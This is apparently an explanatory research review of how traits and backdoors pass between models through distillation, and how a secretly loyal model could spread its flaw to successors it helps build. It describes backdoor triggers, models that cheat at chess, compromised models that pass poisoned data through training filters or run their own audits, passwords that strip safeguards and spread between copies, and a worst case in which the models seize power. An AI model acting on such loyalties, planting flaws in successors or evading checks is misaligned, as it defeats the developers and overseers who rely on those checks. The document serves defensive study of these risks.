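The first experiments suggested that subliminal learning works only between models built on the same base model. For example, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found the same for a skill. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A Qwen student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 44%. A student based on Nemotron, a model from NVIDIA, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although it could learn the task when trained on it directly.

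Tang and colleagues ran thousands of experiments with small models and found transfer between different ones. The table shows how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded every control's, and the median gain among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
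| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A hidden behaviour can therefore pass between models that don't share a starting point, but the effect is usually small. Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after training long enough to weaken the student's general language ability.

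Transfer was more reliable when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues had students write their own text while the teacher supplied these probabilities. A preference for bears passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. But the probabilities included those for animal names, so the signal was sometimes related to the trait. In one pairing, excluding those names removed almost all of the effect.

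Traits also pass between different models more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, preferences passed between model families through answers to everyday questions, even after filters had removed references to the subject. Feng and colleagues report that later investigations found subtle traces of the preference in those answers, which readers could often identify. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a similar effect in existing data. When researchers used one model to select pairs of good and bad answers that fitted a hidden instruction, students based on other models also picked up the trait. Filtering out explicit references to a trait therefore doesn't always stop a student from acquiring it.

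### Do backdoors pass on as well?

A student has to learn more to inherit a backdoor than a preference, because a backdoor includes both a behaviour and the condition that activates it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher with 9 billion weights to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. The teacher did so on 95.5% of those prompts and never on others. It then wrote number sequences, and the researchers kept about 90,000 of the sequences most characteristic of it. The students, which started from the same base model, learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

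The three students answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with a female name (range 15.0% to 38.8%) and 0.0% of those with a male name or no name. They also did so on 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher had never seen in training. The students inherited the backdoor only in part, but they showed no sign of it without the trigger, so they would be as hard to catch with ordinary prompts as the teacher.

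Training on the text alone took far more data. One student learned from 4.5 million number sequences without seeing the teacher's probabilities. It first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples, and its rate of French answers reached 17.0% before falling to 8.5% by the end. The researchers used a different kind of teacher and adapter for this test, so it doesn't measure exactly how much the missing probabilities matter.

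*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training more directly. Its teacher models refused 99% to 100% of prompts that contained a trigger. The students refused at most 1.5% of these prompts before training, and the table shows how often they refused them afterwards.

| Student | Numbers, text only | Ordinary answers, text only | Numbers, probabilities | Ordinary answers, probabilities |
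|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same size as teacher | 0.5% | 3.0% | 9.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen, smaller | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Gemma, same size as teacher | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, smaller | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 56.5% |

These figures are for the most successful of four triggers, a combination of common words such as "name" and "many". The researchers chose words that were frequent in the students' training text, following De Muri and colleagues, who found that backdoors with rare triggers mostly do not survive distillation. The students' training included no examples of the backdoor being triggered, but it probably included the separate words many times. An attacker who could not predict the training text might have less success.

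Broader traits passed through text much more easily. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on questions from a science benchmark, then trained the Gemma student of the same size on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's score on the benchmark rose from 29.3% to 35.9%. The researchers suggest that such knowledge changes a teacher's outputs in many places, whereas a backdoor barely affects them when the trigger is absent. In the theorem's terms, *J*Δ<sub>T</sub> is close to zero on ordinary inputs.

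Probabilities can reveal changes that are almost invisible in text. Suppose a backdoor raises the probability of the word "sorry" at some point in an answer from 0.001 to 0.002. If a student is trained only on text, the word would appear there about once more in every thousand answers, whereas training on the probabilities would expose the student to the doubling every time.

Harmful behaviour that needs no specific trigger can also pass from one model to another. Dubiński and colleagues altered a teacher model so that it cheated at computer chess, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. They then trained student models to match the teacher's probabilities on number sequences, which contained nothing about chess or cheating. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students.

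### Which routes have worked

| Route | Broad traits, such as preferences | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Building on the same weights | Demonstrated | Demonstrated, but survival varies |
| Same base, copying probabilities | Demonstrated | Demonstrated, up to 85.5% |
| Same base, text only | Demonstrated | Mostly failed, but reached 17.0% with 4.5 million examples |
| Different base, copying probabilities | Demonstrated in small models | Demonstrated from larger to smaller models in the same family |
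| Different base, text only | Usually weak through numbers, stronger through ordinary language | Failed in the smaller Qwen and Gemma students |

The risk therefore depends on whether a developer trains the new model on the teacher's text or on its probabilities. DeepSeek used text written by R1 to train smaller models based on Qwen and Llama. These experiments suggest that if R1 had a backdoor with a rare trigger, it would probably not have spread that way. A developer that trains small models on the probabilities of its largest one is at greater risk, because a backdoor in the large model could spread to all of them. Anyone can train on the probabilities of an open-weight model, since having the weights gives access to all of its probabilities.

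The researchers also kept examples of the backdoor in action out of the students' training data, so the experiments don't cover the easiest case for an attacker, though a trigger might turn up naturally in practice. Suppose a company uses the backdoored contract summariser to write training examples for a smaller model. If some of the contracts name the chosen supplier, the teacher will leave out the penalty clauses, and the student will learn directly from those summaries. That would be ordinary data poisoning from the teacher, and it would not require the two models to share a base. Whether it worked would depend on how many such contracts were in the data and whether anyone checked the summaries against them.

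## What could happen when a compromised model helps build its successor?

A model with a hidden flaw could pass it to the next model it helps build, which could then pass it on again. At Anthropic, AI already writes most of the code and helps prepare training data and run safety audits. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this chain separately, but not the whole chain. The least certain part is whether the flaw would survive into the successor. Checking every new generation could make the flaw very unlikely to last for many generations, provided the check doesn't depend on the compromised model.

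### How much of AI development AI already does

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. Before it previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, its model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's new code. By May 2026 the share was more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The prospectus the company filed in October 2026 to sell stock to the public put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90%. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The prospectus doesn't define a contribution or state how much of Claude's code goes into use without human changes.

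According to the prospectus, Claude also takes part in experiments, generates and processes training data, runs automated evaluations and safety audits, and reviews code. Anthropic calls the process of each Claude helping to build the next "closing the loop". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies this as the core of the business plan and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic therefore has a strong commercial reason to give its models more of this work.

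Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026. The share was under 1% in February. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the company used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work. If those models were compromised, they would be helping to measure their own influence.

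The main outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't determine where in that range the true figure is.

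Figures for other developers are scarcer. Banerjee and Aarne cite statements from Microsoft and Google that AI generated 25% to 30% of new code, but those figures are older and probably too low now. Open-weight models also help to build other models. DeepSeek's R1, for example, wrote training text for smaller ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it to write or grade training examples without telling its developer, so this use is hard to measure.

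### What makes a loyalty secret

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without operators, auditors or users knowing. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that made the model. According to the summary of the paper in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, these loyalties vary in activation breadth and action breadth. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour. Action breadth is how far the model chooses its own actions rather than carrying out one that the attacker fixed in advance.

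| | Fixed action | Model chooses its actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow condition** | Leaves out penalty clauses when a contract names one supplier | Pursues a hidden goal by any suitable means after seeing a password |
| **Almost any situation** | Always ranks one company's products first | Looks for chances to help one person in all its work |

A model that takes a fixed action under a narrow condition has an ordinary backdoor that happens to benefit somebody. A model that always favours one company is the easiest of the four to notice. A model that looks everywhere for chances to benefit somebody is the most worrying, because it has no trigger to find. The test models that Lamerton and Roger built had narrow conditions, and it is unknown whether current methods could produce the broadest kind. A capable model already knows who a well-known politician is and roughly what that person wants,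 so an attacker wouldn't have to teach it that. But the attacker would have to give it a lasting disposition to pursue those interests, and nobody knows how much poisoned data that would take.

The definition can be hard to apply. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it hadn't intended this and that the behaviour came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, nobody planted a loyalty. Looking up Musk's opinions also isn't the same as working for him, although answers that followed those opinions could have a similar effect. As with DeepSeek-R1's insecure code, an outsider would need the training records to test the explanation.

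If xAI's explanation is right, a later model could also develop the behaviour without inheriting it from the earlier one, because it would learn the same facts about its maker from the same public sources. An investigator who found a similar bias in two generations would therefore have to rule out a common cause before concluding that the older model had passed it on.

### The cascade argument

Tom Davidson set out the argument in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which he describes as a rough research note. In general form, it has four steps:

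1. A model acquires a hidden flaw or loyalty.
2. The developer's checks miss it.
3. The developer uses the model to produce training data, write code, grade answers or do safety research.
4. Through that work, the next model acquires the same flaw or loyalty.

The new model then goes through the same checks, and the cycle repeats. In Davidson's worst case, AI has almost fully automated AI research, every later system from the company shares the loyalty, and those systems eventually seize power for the principal. The available evidence covers only the individual steps toward this outcome.

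Researchers have already planted hidden flaws in many test models. An attacker with inside access might not need to poison any data. Forethought points out that it could be easier to replace a deployed model with an unaudited copy that the attacker has made secretly loyal. Davidson suspects that the leading companies don't yet reliably prevent this.

The chance of catching the flaw depends on what the checker knows and can access. In January 2026, Davidson thought that audits using only prompts and replies could probably catch a secret loyalty. In May, such audits missed the loyalties in Lamerton and Roger's models unless the auditor knew whom the loyalty served. Those loyalties were narrow, and one that affected more situations would give an auditor more chances to notice it. The developer also has the training data, and Lamerton reports that monitoring the dataset revealed the same loyalties.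 A developer who searches its own data is thus more likely to find a hidden loyalty than someone who has only downloaded the model.

The evidence is strongest for the step in which the model gains influence. Anthropic's prospectus describes Claude working on training data, code, evaluations and safety audits. This work doesn't necessarily give Claude control over the next model, because people and other software also decide what goes into it.

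The evidence is weakest that the flaw would survive into the successor. A successor can inherit a backdoor if it is built from the old model's weights, but in the distillation experiments backdoors mostly failed to spread through text alone. The teacher models in those experiments produced ordinary outputs and did not try to spread the backdoor, so the results provide little evidence about a model that tries to pass on a loyalty.

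### Accidents, plans and unplanted goals

Suppose a coding model has a backdoor that makes it write insecure code under certain conditions, and its developer asks it to write the software that filters the next model's training data. The backdoor could leave a security hole in the filter, but it would have no particular tendency to make the filter let through documents that plant the same backdoor in the next model. The backdoor could spread by accident only if the model's output contained the behaviour itself, for example as insecure programs that the next model learns from.

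A secretly loyal model that understood its situation could deliberately use the same task to serve its principal, by writing a filter that let chosen documents through or giving high grades to answers that favoured the principal. Unlike an accidental flaw, which depends on the routes that happen to carry it, the model could try whichever route was open and repeat the attempt for each new model.

A human attacker could also supply the plan. In one of Davidson's scenarios, a password removes all the model's safeguards, and an insider uses the unrestricted model to help plant a loyalty in later models. If copies of the same model monitor the company's systems, the password could work on them too. In another scenario, copies that have seen a password pass it to other copies as they work, until most of the copies in use are affected. Both scenarios require an attacker inside the company, but the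 model doesn't need to have formed a goal of its own during ordinary training.

A model might still develop such a goal without anyone planting it. Anthropic has warned that rare cases of misalignment could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The effect on later models might resemble that of a planted loyalty, but auditors would have to investigate the goal differently. A planted loyalty has a beneficiary, so auditors can test whether the model favours likely candidates, which Kwon and colleagues see as an advantage for the defender. Planting it may also have left poisoned examples in the training data. A goal the model developed by itself might have no human beneficiary, and there would be no poisoned data to find.

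### Surviving five generations

A simple calculation shows how much a check at each generation could help. Assume that a flaw has a 90% chance of passing from one model to the next. The chance that it survives five generations is

$$
0.9^5\approx 0.59
$$

Now suppose the developer adds an independent check that catches half of the flaws that would otherwise have passed, and removes them. The chance of surviving each generation falls to 45%, and the chance of surviving all five is

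$$
(0.9\times 0.5)^5=0.45^5\approx 0.018
$$

or about 2%. A check that misses half of all flaws is poor on any single model, yet five such checks in a row would stop nearly every flaw.

Whether a flaw survives from one generation to the next depends on whether each check gives a new chance of catching it. If the developer asks the compromised model to run the check, it might catch few or no flaws like its own. Even an unrelated checker may miss the same flaws every time. Suppose every audit tests for loyalty to the same 50 of 100 possible principals. The first audit catches half of all loyalties, but any loyalty it misses will escape every later audit too.

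| Check at each generation | Chance of surviving five generations |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Independent, catches half each time | 2% |
| Independent, but always misses the same half | 30% |
| Run by the compromised model, catches 10% | 35% |
| Run by the compromised model, catches nothing | 59% |

The compromised model does the most damage if the developer trusts its reports. After five clean reports, the developer might give the next model more freedom than it would if it had run no checks and knew that the model's safety was still an open question.

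Nobody has measured the 90% rate, and the result depends heavily on it. Even with no checks, a flaw with a 50% chance of passing to each new generation would survive five generations only 3% of the time. At 10%, the chance would be 1 in 100,000. If the low rates of backdoor transfer through text are typical, accidental flaws would usually die out quickly. A rate near 90% is more plausible when developers keep building on the same weights or when something actively restores the flaw.

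Open-weight models complicate the calculation because one model can have many successors. Suppose each model helps to build three others, giving 243 models in the fifth generation. If a flawed model has a 90% chance of passing the flaw to each successor, about 143 of the 243 would have it on average. The independent check lowers that average to about 4.5, but the expected number still grows with each generation because each flawed model passes the flaw to an average of 1.35 successors (3 × 0.45). The expected number would shrink only if the check caught more than 63% of flaws. A check that is good enough for one company's line of models may therefore fail to stop a flaw from spreading through the successors of a popular open model.

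### Could present models do it?

Banerjee and Aarne write that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker. Davidson thinks the attacks could be catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research. An attacker would also have reason to wait, because a loyalty planted in a model that can't pass it on has to be planted again in each successor, risking discovery each time.

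This is a good reason to doubt that a deliberate cascade is under way, but it may not hold for long. Anthropic tested Claude's choice of the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Europa Press reported in November 2026 that Anthropic believed it was close to its threshold for drastically faster progress (*Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

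Skill at research also doesn't imply skill at sabotage. To plant a loyalty secretly, a model would have to understand how its developer monitors it and avoid leaving evidence over a long project. The figures above don't measure these abilities. Accidental spread doesn't require them, so this objection applies only to deliberate sabotage.

### Would the flaw fade or somebody notice?

A trait that spreads by accident would probably fade, because the new model learns from a huge amount of material that the old one never touched. That material offers less protection against deliberate poisoning, because the number of documents needed to plant a simple backdoor stayed almost constant as the training data grew. A model that could add a few hundred documents to every training run wouldn't have to rely on the flaw surviving from the last one. But no experiment has established that a few hundred documents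 could plant a loyalty as complex as the one in Davidson's worst case.

The other common objection is that many people and tools review the work. If passing on a loyalty took 50 separate changes, and reviewers had an independent 5% chance of noticing each, the chance that every change went unnoticed would be only about 8%:

$$
0.95^{50}\approx 0.077
$$

Even weak review is a serious obstacle to a plan with many steps, but review is getting harder as output grows. If an engineer's output rises 45-fold while the time available for reading it stays the same, work that once got an hour of review gets 80 seconds. Claude also does some of the reviewing at Anthropic, and it may miss the same problems in review that it missed when writing the code.

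Whether review would stop a cascade depends more on how many reviewers work independently of the compromised model than on how many there are in total, because ten copies of that model may catch no more than one would.

### Labelling what models write

A developer can label every training example that a model wrote, graded or edited, and record which version of the model did it. If someone later finds a flaw in that model, the developer can identify the affected data, remove it and retrain. Without these labels, the developer might have to discard all the training data produced while the model was in use.

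Forethought recommends extra caution with data generated partway through training. An attacker with access to the half-trained model might be able to design harmless-looking examples that push its weights in a chosen direction. Davidson suggests that companies use such data only if they have tracked and vetted its origin. Experiments on subliminal learning support this caution, because traits passed most easily between models that started from the same weights. A useful label would therefore record the model's base as well as its name.

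Labels that identify the source of training data help investigators choose which examples to check, but they don't show whether an example is harmful. They also don't cover AI-written text on the public web, which has no reliable record of its author. If a compromised model can edit the labels, they may lead investigators away from the affected data.

### Using unrelated models as checkers

A developer could use a model with a different origin to grade the data, review the code and audit the successor. In the calculation above, an independent check made the difference between 59% and 2%. Open-weight models are useful for this because a developer can run one privately and keep a fixed copy from before the suspected flaw appeared.

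Two models from different companies may be related. Both could have learned from the same poisoned web pages, or from text written by the same open-weight model. Some traits also pass between model families through ordinary language. To judge how independent two models are, a developer would need both models' training histories, which most open-weight models don't include. An older or smaller model used as a checker may also miss subtle tampering by a more capable one.

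An attacker can also target the checker. In 2026, Bowers and colleagues used only 32 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in a classifier that blocks dangerous requests. The classifier's ordinary performance dropped so little that testers could miss the change. Using different checkers with different owners would make an attack harder, but the developer would also have to protect each checker's training.

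### Keeping records that a model cannot change

Davidson distinguishes three levels of protection by what a company does.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits the finished model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |

He suspects that the leading companies are at Plan C, and expects Plan B to be inadequate in the long run. A complete record would stop an attacker from adding data that nobody can find later, and let auditors search the data after seeing how the model behaves. Lamerton's result with dataset monitoring suggests how valuable that could be. But the Phantom Transfer attack showed that people can have the poisoned data and still not recognise it.

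Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time the attacks could be catastrophic, partly because capable AI will speed up the engineering. Companies would then be relying on the suspect models to build the system that records those models' work. It would be safer to build that system earlier, while people can still review most of the code, and to deny AI agents permission to alter the records.

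Even with good records, a company may never be certain that a model is clean. Banerjee and Aarne therefore include AI control among their defences, which means treating the model as possibly compromised and trying to detect and block harmful actions while the model is working. When a model helps train its successor, a company could limit which files the model can change and require a person to approve any new source of training data. Anthropic now proposes to measure how well it oversees its agents' actions, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

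These measures mainly protect a large developer's own line of models. A small company that uses an open-weight model to write training data can label that data and have an unrelated model check it, but usually can't get the records of how the open-weight model was made.
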